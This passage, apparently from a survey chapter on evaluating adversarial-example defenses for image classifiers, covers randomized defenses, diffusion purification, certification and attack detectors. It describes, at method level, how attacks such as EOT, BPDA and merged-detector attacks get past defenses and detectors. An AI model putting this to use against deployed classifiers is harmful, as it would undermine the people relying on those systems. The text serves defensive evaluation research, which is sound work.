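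High confidence mainly helps in transfer attacks. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers, each on half of the training data, then built adversarial examples on one and tried them on the other. As they raised the confidence parameter κ from 0 to 20, the success rate rose steadily to almost 100%. Defensive distillation on the second classifier made transfer harder but did not prevent it, since the attack then needed κ = 40 to reach 100%.

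Those attacks had no perturbation budget, so the examples with κ = 40 probably changed the images more than those with κ = 20. This matters little for defensive distillation, because Carlini and Wagner also defeated it directly, on every image, with only slightly larger changes than an ordinary network required. But a transfer attack can refute a claim of robustness within ε only if its examples stay within ε. To test such a claim, an evaluator should maximize the margin within that budget rather than fix κ and accept whatever distance results.

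### Minimum perturbation or maximum confidence

An attack that looks for the largest margin within a budget is a maximum-confidence attack, the kind that Biggio and Roli recommend for testing security. The two approaches solve different problems:

- A minimum-perturbation attack minimizes D(x, x′) on the condition that f(x′) ≠ y.
- A maximum-confidence attack maximizes max Zᵢ(x′) − Z_y(x′), over all i ≠ y, on the condition that D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

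For a chosen class t, the maximum-confidence attack maximizes Zₜ(x′) minus the highest other logit.

Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should have the smallest possible perturbation, and trace it to the purpose of the early work on neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues, who described adversarial examples for deep networks in 2014, wanted to learn which features of an image a network relied on. They looked for the smallest changes that would alter its answer, expecting visible changes to the objects or the background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. Biggio's group had started from spam and malware, where an attacker who can make larger changes has no reason to stop as soon as the classifier's answer flips.

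Biggio and Roli's second argument is about what a test can guarantee. If an evaluator attacks with maximum confidence at each budget, the resulting curve shows how far accuracy falls when no change exceeds ε. They say minimum-perturbation attacks give a guarantee only for an average level of perturbation.

This objection applies to the average distance but not to the individual distances, which an evaluator can use to draw the same curve. When the attacker has the classifier itself and any error counts as a success, both attacks give the same success rate if they are optimal. Real attacks are imperfect, so one may still find errors that the other misses.

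Maximum confidence is more useful when the attacker doesn't know exactly how the target will respond. Suppose an attacker builds an image on a surrogate, and the target's dog-minus-cat margin may differ from the surrogate's by up to 1.5. An image with a margin of 0.4 on the surrogate could leave cat ahead by 1.1 on the target, but with a margin of 2, dog would lead by at least 0.5. The same reasoning applies if the image has to work after compression, or if the system rejects answers below a confidence threshold. Carlini and colleagues recommend high-confidence examples for transfer tests.

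Minimum-perturbation attacks have the advantage of locating a classifier's nearest errors without a preset ε. Maximum-confidence attacks don't show how close the nearest error is. If one produces a margin of 2 at a budget of 8/255, the nearest error might be at 7/255 or at 1/255.

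## Measuring success against randomized classifiers

The goals above assume that a classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, but a randomized classifier may not. If it adds random noise to each image or compresses each one by a random amount, it might label the altered cat from the first section a dog on one call and a cat on the next. The evaluator then has to decide how many calls to make and how many wrong answers count as a successful attack.

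### Four definitions of success

Let f(x; r) be the class predicted for x when the classifier's random choices are r. Each new set of choices is a draw. For an altered image x′ with true label y, let

p = Pr[f(x′; r) ≠ y]

be the share of draws that the image fools. If the draws are independent, p determines the result under every definition:

| Definition | Formula | p = 30% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
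| One draw | Success with probability p | 30% | 60% |
| Expectation | Average accuracy is 1 − p | 70% accuracy | 40% accuracy |
| Majority vote of K draws | Success with probability Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, over all i > K/2 | 0.001% for K = 101 | 98% for K = 101 |
| At least once in k tries | Success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 97% for k = 10 | 99.99% for k = 10 |

C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of K. The vote formula assumes K is odd and all the wrong answers name the same class. If the wrong answers are spread over several classes, the true class can win with fewer than half the votes, and the attack succeeds less often.

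If an image fools 30% of a randomized classifier's draws, the expected accuracy on that image is 70%. The image fools a majority vote of 101 draws only about once in 80,000 votes, but in ten tries against single draws it almost always succeeds at least once. Voting helps the defender only if the image fools less than half of single draws. An image that fools 60% of them fools the 101-draw vote 98% of the time.

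The right definition depends on how people use the system. One draw suits a filter that checks each upload once and allows no retries. Expectation suits a spammer who sends the same picture to a million mailboxes and wants as many copies as possible to arrive. A vote is appropriate only if the deployed system takes one, which requires K times the computation. The last definition suits an attacker who needs a single success and can try again. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, give the example of a login system that blocks users after about ten attempts, and point out that spammers and phishers often face no such limit. Without a limit, any p above zero is eventually enough, and at p = 1% the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 69 tries.

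Average accuracy over a test set under one definition of success isn't enough to calculate it under another. Suppose that every altered image fools classifier A on 30% of draws, while 30% of the images fool classifier B on every draw and the rest never do. Both have an expected accuracy of 70%. B's accuracy stays at 70% however many draws are made, but A's falls to about 3% against an attacker with ten tries and rises to nearly 100% with a majority vote of 101 draws. To convert between definitions, an evaluator needs to estimate the probability that each image fools the classifier on a single draw.

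### Fresh and fixed randomness

Classifier B behaves as if the defender had made its random choices once, at deployment, and reused them for every call, so submitting the same image again gives the same answer. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that fixed randomness is therefore safer against an attacker who keeps trying. They call the advantage of repeated tries the "Nag Factor", after children who ask for something until their parents give in.

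One experiment tested a defense that adds noise to several copies of an image and takes a vote on the class. The attacker only resubmitted the same image. For each CIFAR-10 test image, the classifier labeled 100,000 noisy copies, and the labels were divided into groups that each cast one vote. When the defense used fresh noise on every try, accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, even with 100 copies per vote. Accuracy stayed constant in a version that used the same noise every time.

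Fresh randomness is more vulnerable than fixed randomness only on average, although Lucas and colleagues say it always is. If a classifier that draws fresh noise on each try gets an image right 90% of the time, it gets the image right on both of two tries with probability 81%. A classifier with fixed noise that happens to be bad for that image gets it wrong on every try.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep fresh randomness secret, but fixed randomness can leak, like the keys discussed earlier. An attacker who learns the noise can treat the classifier as an ordinary deterministic one. A claim about a randomized defense therefore has to state whether the noise changes between calls and whether the attacker knows it.

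Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness makes it hard for evaluators to tell whether an attack failed because there were no adversarial examples or because its gradients were noisy. If the randomness is fixed, an evaluator can check by brute force. They restricted the permitted changes to between one and six directions, then searched that smaller space with both a grid of points and a gradient attack. On an undefended network, one run of the gradient attack found 92% of the images that any method showed to be vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. On k-WTA, the gradient-masking defense from the black-box section, the figures were 63% and 95%. They recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defense also test a deterministic version.

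### Expectation over transformation

The standard attack on a randomized classifier is expectation over transformation (EOT). Since the attacker can't know the next draw, they look for one image that works on average. If tᵣ is the random transformation that the defense applies and L is the loss, the attacker solves

max E[ L(f(tᵣ(x′)), y) ], over all x′ such that D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where E is the average over draws of r. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which gives a simple procedure:

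1. Start from the clean image or a random point within the budget.
2. Draw n random transformations, often 10 or 20, and apply each to the current image.
3. For each transformed copy, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image before the transformation.
4. Average the n gradients, take a step in that direction, and move the image back inside the budget if necessary.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new transformations.
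6. Test the final image on draws that the attack has not used.

If three draws give gradients of +3, −1 and +1 for a pixel, the average is +1 and the attacker brightens the pixel. An attacker who used only the second draw would darken it.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT against a defense that randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros in a random position. Its designers had tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten of ten trials, a much stricter test than any in the table above. An image with p = 30% would pass it about six times in a million. This definition strongly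 favors the defender, which leaves little room to dispute the result.

EOT maximizes the average loss, which is only a proxy for p. Suppose a two-class classifier assigns the true class a probability of 45% on every draw for image A, but 1% on a fifth of the draws and 80% on the rest for image B. With log loss, B has the higher average, 1.10 against 0.80, so EOT selects B even though it is misclassified on only 20% of draws, while A is misclassified on all of them.

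### The barrage of random transforms

In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed a defense with far more randomness, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). It picks several transformations from ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, zooming and added noise, and applies them in random order with random settings. The researchers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses.

Raff and colleagues had tested BaRT with EOT, but some of BaRT's transformations have no useful gradient. For these, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the real transformation when computing the prediction and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Their approximations were small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation.

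Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, suspected that these imitations were poor. Raff and colleagues helped with details but could not release their code or model, so Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and 40 attack steps. Accuracy without an attack was about 88%:

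| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, only the 21 with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly BPDA with trained networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Treat every transformation as if it changed nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| True gradient where one exists, BPDA elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The trained imitations worked worse than ignoring the transformations. In an imitation network, each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but cropping moves pixels much farther in the 224-pixel-wide images. The attack also passed gradients through several imitations in a row, so one bad approximation could spoil the result.

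To test whether better transformations could make this kind of defense work, Sitawarin and colleagues tuned one to be as robust as possible. It used only differentiable transformations and averaged the network's probabilities over several draws. They also improved the attack by averaging the logits over draws before computing the loss, favoring the parts of the gradient that vary least between draws, and using momentum to smooth out the remaining noise.

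| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Improved attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

The tuned defense would have looked strong on Imagenette if it had been tested only with ordinary EOT. The improved attack reduced its accuracy to far below the 37.1% that an adversarially trained network without randomness kept.

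These accuracies are expected values, which Sitawarin and colleagues estimated by making each adversarial image once, classifying it ten times with different random seeds, and averaging the results. They mention a different and perhaps more realistic threat model, in which a single error counts as a successful attack. When they counted AutoAttack's results that way, over every call made during the attack, accuracy on Imagenette was 77.3% instead of 85.5%. AutoAttack stops at the first error, which may be due to chance when the classifier is randomized.

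### What randomized smoothing certifies

Randomized smoothing is the noise-and-vote defense that Lucas and colleagues resubmitted images to. It comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g(x) as the class that an ordinary classifier f is most likely to predict when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. If f predicts the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

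R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. On ImageNet, their classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5, which would allow an attacker to change 100 pixel values by about 13 out of 255. Its accuracy without an attack was 67%.

The guarantee covers the vote and not the individual draws. With two classes, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and Cohen and colleagues show that at distance d the share of correct draws can fall as low as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 90%, the radius is 0.64:

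| Distance from the clean image | Lowest possible share of correct draws | Answer of g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | Correct |
| 0.3 | 75% | Correct |
| 0.6 | 53% | Correct |
| 0.64 | 50% | No longer guaranteed |

At a distance of 0.6, g is certified, but the classification of a single noisy copy may still be wrong 47% of the time. At that rate, a system that classified one copy per call would almost certainly make an error within ten calls.

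The theorem describes g, which returns the most likely class over all possible noise, and even a real vote over sampled noise only approximates g. In the same worst case, a vote of 101 draws would be wrong about a quarter of the time, while a vote of 10,001 would almost never be wrong. Cohen and colleagues estimate the probabilities by sampling, so their certificates hold with a high probability that the user chooses, and the system can refuse to answer when the vote is close.

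Fixing the noise removes the guarantee, because an attacker who knows the noise can tailor the attack to those particular samples. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their experiments a gradient attack did equally well against fresh and fixed noise once the vote included about five copies.

### Diffusion purification

Much of the recent dispute over randomized defenses concerns diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classification. Their defense, DiffPure, first mixes the image with random noise:

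x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise, which involves further random choices, and an ordinary network classifies the result. A smaller α hides more of the attacker's change but also more of the original image.

Attacking DiffPure requires a gradient through every denoising step, but the usual way of computing it takes too much memory because it stores all the intermediate images. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs those images by solving a second equation backward. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they reported 70.64% accuracy and claimed an improvement of up to 5.44 points over the best adversarially trained networks.

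Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned both the gradient and the attack. The adjoint method is exact in theory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. They replaced it with a shorter denoising process, whose gradient fits in memory. Using an ordinary iterative gradient attack with EOT, with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, they measured 74.38% accuracy with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with their own. Even with the better gradient, accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.60%. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purification defense, reports a similar 45.83% for DiffPure.

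Kassis and colleagues (2025) found errors in the later gradient code too. For example, rounding could make the denoising model run at slightly different time steps in the backward pass than in the forward pass. They also objected to testing each finished image on a single draw. With corrected gradients, they tested DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images under two other definitions of a successful attack. Accuracy was 39.45% with a vote over ten purified copies of each image, and 17.19% when one error among the ten copies counted as a successful attack.

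The 17.19% comes from a stricter test of the defense than "once in ten tries" suggests. Kassis and colleagues describe an evaluator that purifies ten copies at every step of the attack and stops at the first error, so an attacker gets up to 1,000 draws over 100 steps. This measure is appropriate for a phisher who can keep submitting new versions, but not for the login system that blocks users after ten attempts.

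*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the once-in-ten measure. It also argued that EOT is a poor attack on purification because it averages useful gradients with misleading ones. DiffHammer's attack concentrates on the draws that look vulnerable, but Kassis and colleagues dispute that this helps. With correct gradients, the two attacks differed by three images out of 256 against DiffPure under the vote, and DiffHammer's attack did clearly worse against a second purification defense.

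Another group of papers asks how much of DiffPure's robustness would remain if the attacker knew the noise. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 with the same budget:

| Noise during the attack and the test | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh each time | Gradient from one draw per step | 71.9% |
| Fresh each time | EOT | 59.3% |
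| Fixed, and the same in both | Gradient with that noise | 23.7% |

They call the 23.7% the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. They consider EOT a transfer attack because it targets an average over random draws, while the test uses a single draw. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) likewise concludes that these defenses depend on randomness to evade attacks and do little to remove the perturbation.

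However, the attacker in the last row is stronger than the usual white-box attacker, because knowing the noise lets them choose the best image for each draw instead of one image for all draws. With optimal attacks, accuracy against known noise cannot exceed expected accuracy against fresh noise, but it may be much lower even when there is no gradient masking. The 23.7% describes a system whose fixed noise has leaked. For fresh noise and a single draw, the lower figures of about 46% from Lee and Kim and *ADBM* are more relevant, though they are still only upper bounds.

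Lucas and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from the same kind of comparison. They measured 88% accuracy for DiffPure with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise, and inferred that most of the robustness came from the denoising. They used the gradient attack from AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim later found weak against DiffPure, so the 67% figure is probably far too high.

Researchers still use weak gradients because good ones take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that attacking a purification defense on 64 images took two days on two high-end graphics processors. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests with BPDA and EOT, citing this kind of computational demand. Yet *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the simplest form of BPDA, which treats the purifier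 as if it changed nothing, works for blurring and compression but poorly for diffusion, because diffusion substantially alters even clean images. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness and gives the attacker the random number generator and its seed. It reports an average accuracy of 66.23% over three distances, but that test also relies on BPDA. Every call to this defense returns the same answer, which settles which definition of success applies, but an evaluator still needs an accurate gradient.

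## Measuring success against classifiers that detect or abstain

A classifier may also decline to answer. Some classifiers refuse an input when their highest probability is too low, and others have a separate detector that looks for signs of an attack. Both designs add one more output, written ⊥. To succeed, the attacker now needs an image that the system accepts and misclassifies:

f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}

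Suppose the classifier from the first section refuses any image whose top probability is below 0.70. It accepts the clean cat image, at 0.72, and refuses the altered one, because dog has only 0.59. Ignoring truck, dog reaches 0.70 when its logit exceeds cat's by ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85. Truck's small share raises this to about 0.9, compared with 0.4 now. If the logits keep changing at the same rate, the attacker needs a perturbation about a third larger, which may exceed the budget. A minimum-perturbation attack that ignores the threshold would stop at the first change of class, where the classifier still refuses the image, and make the classifier look safer than it is.

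### How to score a refusal

Researchers score refusals of perturbed images in three main ways:

- **Never an error.** Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, requires the classifier to get the clean image right, then lets it refuse any altered version.
- **Always an error.** This is ordinary robust accuracy, with a refusal treated like a wrong class.
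- **An error only when the perturbation is small.** Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, choose a fraction α of the budget and count refusals as errors only within αε.

The third rule includes the other two. The robust error R(α) is the share of test images for which at least one of these holds:

f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ αε

f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

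Setting α = 0 gives the first rule, under which only refusals of clean images count, and α = 1 gives the second. Chen and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve.

For the cat image, suppose the budget is just large enough for the original attack, and the logits change at a constant rate on the way there. Cat's probability falls below 0.70 after about 8% of the change, and the classifier refuses every image from there to the edge of the budget. If the attacker has no better direction to try, the verdict depends on the rule:

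| Refusals of perturbed images count as errors | Is the classifier robust on the cat image? |
|---|---|
| Never | Yes |
| Within 5% of the budget | Yes |
| Within 10% of the budget | No |
| Always | No |

Whether refusals count as errors can matter just as much in a real test. Chen and colleagues built a digit classifier that refuses an image if a small further change would alter the predicted class. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, its robust accuracy was 95.8% when refusals of perturbed images never counted as errors, and at most 0.4% when they always did.

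### When the attacker wants a refusal

Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that abstains from classifying a slightly altered speed-limit sign. The car may be unable to determine how to react and may need a person to take over. An attacker who wants to disrupt the car then succeeds without causing a misclassification. In Barreno and colleagues' older terms, this violates availability rather than integrity.

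Making a classifier abstain is often much easier than making it accept a wrong label, because the attacker lowers the highest class probability instead of raising the probability of a wrong class. For the cat image, this takes only 8% of the original perturbation.

Chen and colleagues penalize a classifier for refusing images with small perturbations because a good classifier should be able to handle them. For a large perturbation, refusal may be the best available answer. They also consider a gradual penalty of (1 − r/ε)ᵗ for refusing a perturbation of size r. With t = 2, refusing a perturbation of size ε/2 is penalized a quarter as much as an error. These penalties suit a defender who mainly fears wrong answers. If the attacker wants to cause refusals, any refusal within ε is a success, so the evaluator should use α = 1.

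### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

A system that refuses every input never gives a wrong answer. More generally, a detector that rejects inputs more readily stops more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little unless the evaluator fixes the false-alarm rate on clean inputs. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it raises no false alarms, or useless if it flags many natural images. They suggest reporting at least the share of adversarial examples caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

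In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) set their threshold so that the classifier refuses at most 1% of the clean images it would have classified correctly. They choose it using only held-out clean images, so they can't tune it to the attacks in the test. They don't report AUC, the measure used for the trapdoor defense, because AUC also covers thresholds at which the classifier would refuse too many clean images.

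Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when adversarial images are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial and a detector with that rate catches 90% of them, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. At the 5% rate that Chen and colleagues used for color images, it would raise 4,995 false alarms.

A false-alarm rate measured on clean test images may also be too optimistic for real use. Carlini and colleagues note that in some settings a classifier may refuse adversarial examples but must still handle images with ordinary noise. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines a similar problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a language model's safety rules. It tests whether thresholds set on curated harmless prompts still give the intended false-alarm rates, 5% and 1%, on traffic like that of a deployed system.

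The error rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose that, out of 100 images, an attacker can find an accepted but misclassified version of 20, and the classifier refuses every permitted version of another 20, including the clean one. Stutz and colleagues divide by the number of images with at least one accepted version, which gives an error of 20/80 = 25%. Tramèr's definition counts the refused clean images as errors, which gives 40/100 = 40%.

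### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study tested three attackers against ten detectors from seven papers, including the one that adds an "adversarial" class to the network. In this table, distances are mean ℓ2 distances, and the undefended digit classifier needed 2.05:

| What the detector uses | Oblivious attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always succeeded, distance 2.26 |
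| Second network that examines the image | Caught 98% on digits | Always succeeded, distance 2.31 |
| Second network that examines inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Classifier limited to the main components | Not reported | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
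| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on digits, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Missed sets of 100 adversarial digits | Not needed |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Distance 3.81 on digits |
| Disagreement when random neurons are off (dropout) | Caught 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, distance 3.68 on digits |
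| Blurring before classification | Stopped 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase in distance |

Principal components are patterns that add up to an image, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The last components contributed far more to adversarial digits than to natural ones, which looked like a general sign of an attack. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of the images. Border pixels are almost always exactly zero in this dataset, and the attack had changed them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such borders.

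To attack a network and its detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with an extra class for refusal. Let Z_D be the detector's score, positive when it flags an image. The refusal class gets the logit

(Z_D + 1) · max Zᵢ

If the highest ordinary logit is 3.6 and Z_D is 0.5, the refusal logit is 5.4 and the merged classifier refuses. If Z_D is −0.5, the refusal logit is 1.8 and the classifier returns its ordinary prediction. The attacker can then run a standard targeted attack on the merged classifier.

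The same method failed against the dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the attempts. The objective was hard to optimize because the detector's uncertainty score came from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner then sampled many versions of the network with different neurons switched off, and looked for an image that all of them would put in the target class. That raised the success rate to 98%. An evaluator who stopped after the first method could have accurately reported that the detector caught 60% of attacks from someone who knew everything about it.

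The third attacker knew the method but not the detector's parameters, and trained a copy of the detector on separate data. Keeping the parameters secret added little protection. The attacker succeeded against the extra-class detector 98% of the time at a mean distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an undefended network. Against dropout, it succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with somewhat larger changes.

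Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the oblivious attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Dropout was the most effective. Attackers had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much to evade it, though people still couldn't see the change. Carlini and colleagues report that the two researchers later regretted not making clear that the oblivious attacker was only a first check.

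### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Detecting an attack seems easier than undoing it, since the system doesn't have to recover the right label. Tramèr proved that the advantage is limited. From any detector that is robust at distance ε, one can build a classifier that never refuses and is equally robust at ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x′, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts the image, return its label.
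2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

This works when the detector is robust on the clean image x and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x′. If the detector accepts x′, its label is correct. If it rejects x′, the search in step 2 will find an image, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x, so the detector labels it correctly too. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

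Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. However, the detector's accuracy on clean images may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

The classifier in this proof is impractical, because step 2 means searching every image in the permitted region. Its use is as a check on published claims. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any that researchers have managed to build, either the detector is a breakthrough or its evaluation was too weak. Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, and 12 implied classifiers more robust than the state of the art. Some examples are:

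| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed accuracy with refusals allowed | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

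Many papers report only a false-alarm rate and a miss rate. For these, Tramèr calculates a lower bound on robust accuracy by subtracting both rates and the error on clean images from 100%. One detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a clean error of 5%, missed at most 19% of attacks and raised at most 20% false alarms, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be at least 56% at an ℓ2 distance of 4. The best classifier reached 10% at distance 2. The Raghuram paper used adaptive attacks, but they were probably weak. For digits, it allowed changes larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of another class, so an attacker could have defeated any detector.

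Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the result as the worst case. Passing Tramèr's check doesn't make a claim true, however, and the claim by Roth and colleagues passes only because it isn't surprising enough to fail.

The theorem doesn't prove that strong detectors are impossible. Someone might find a way to gain robustness from heavy computation at classification time, though Tramèr thinks current evidence points to a shortage of training data rather than computing power. In support, he notes that the best certified results for the two tasks nearly match. One method certified 39% accuracy for classification at 4/255, and another certified 37% at 8/255 with refusals allowed.

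The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, because their size is usually measured by the number of neighboring pixels changed, which violates that inequality. The proof also applies only to claims about every permitted image, so a detector claimed to stop only attackers with 1,000 queries, for example, need not imply a robust classifier.

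### Training a classifier to abstain

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the right class everywhere within the budget, but attackers can often find errors just outside it. Stutz and colleagues trained the network to become unsure instead. For each training image, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) finds the permitted change δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability. It then trains the network to output

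λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for all classes), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)¹⁰

At the edge of the budget, λ is zero and the network should give every class equal probability. The hope is that its confidence also stays low beyond the budget, so that the threshold catches attacks that were not used in training.

Stutz and colleagues tested this with up to seven attacks per distance, adapted most of them to maximize confidence in a wrong class, and kept the worst result for each image. Both methods in the table could refuse images, with the threshold set at 1% false alarms. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and the figures are errors among accepted images:

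| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT did much better against the unfamiliar ℓ2 attack, but on CIFAR-10 it gained almost nothing against larger ℓ∞ changes. It was also unusually hard to test. On SVHN, the best single attack run caused an error rate of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for all runs combined. For adversarial training, a single run came close to the combined result.

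Chen and colleagues later attacked CCAT with stronger methods and scored it under different rules. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 5% false alarms:

| Defense | Refusals never count | Count within 5% of the budget | Count within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Consistency check | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |

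When refusals never counted, CCAT was robust on 27.7% of the images, but an attacker could force it to refuse every one of those with a change of at most 0.4/255. The training formula probably explains this. With ten classes and a change of only a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35, so the network learns to give the true class a probability of just 41%. (An ordinary image file stores whole pixel values and can't hold a change of 0.4, but a change of 1 would probably do the same.)

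The digit classifier described earlier uses the consistency check, which runs a short gradient attack on each incoming image and refuses to classify it if the predicted class changes. The check is much like the detector in Tramèr's reverse construction, but its search is approximate. For CIFAR-10, it takes ten extra forward and backward passes per image. The method's accuracy is at most 45.9% when every refusal counts as an error. Its designers' own attacks were more effective than AutoAttack, which left accuracy at 61.5% when refusals never counted as errors.

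### Detectors tested in 2026

Recent papers on detectors usually include an attacker who knows about the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts a detector from one network to another, ends its evaluation with attacks designed to both cause an error and evade detection. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on one attack, then tests it on four others and on a detector-aware attack. The four unfamiliar attacks show that the detector doesn't depend only on quirks of the training attack, but none of them is designed to evade it, so the detector-aware test is more informative about security.

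*USAD* (2026) gives its white-box attacker access to both the classifier and the detector. The attacker maximizes the sum of the classification losses over a set of images, minus the detector's score for the whole set. As written, the formula has no weight to balance the two parts, so the attack could keep raising the loss on images the classifier already gets wrong instead of lowering the detection score. Carlini's attack on the trapdoor defense worked far better when he alternated between fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and trying the same against *USAD* would be a natural further test.

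A joint attack can also fail by evading the detector without fooling the classifier. *Learning to Verify* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report how often the attack succeeds as well as how often the detector catches it, so that a weak attack doesn't make the detector look better than it is.

Some detectors examine a user's history of queries instead of a single image, since query-based attacks send many similar inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack called OARS evaded its detector, but only by adding a substantial amount of noise. It argues that this defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack and that any other adaptive attack would need similarly large changes. However noisy the images look, OARS broke the defense if they stayed within the stated perturbation budget, ε. If they exceeded it, the attack failed, but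 one failed attack is weak evidence that all others will fail too.

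## Attacks said to fall outside a defense's stated threat model

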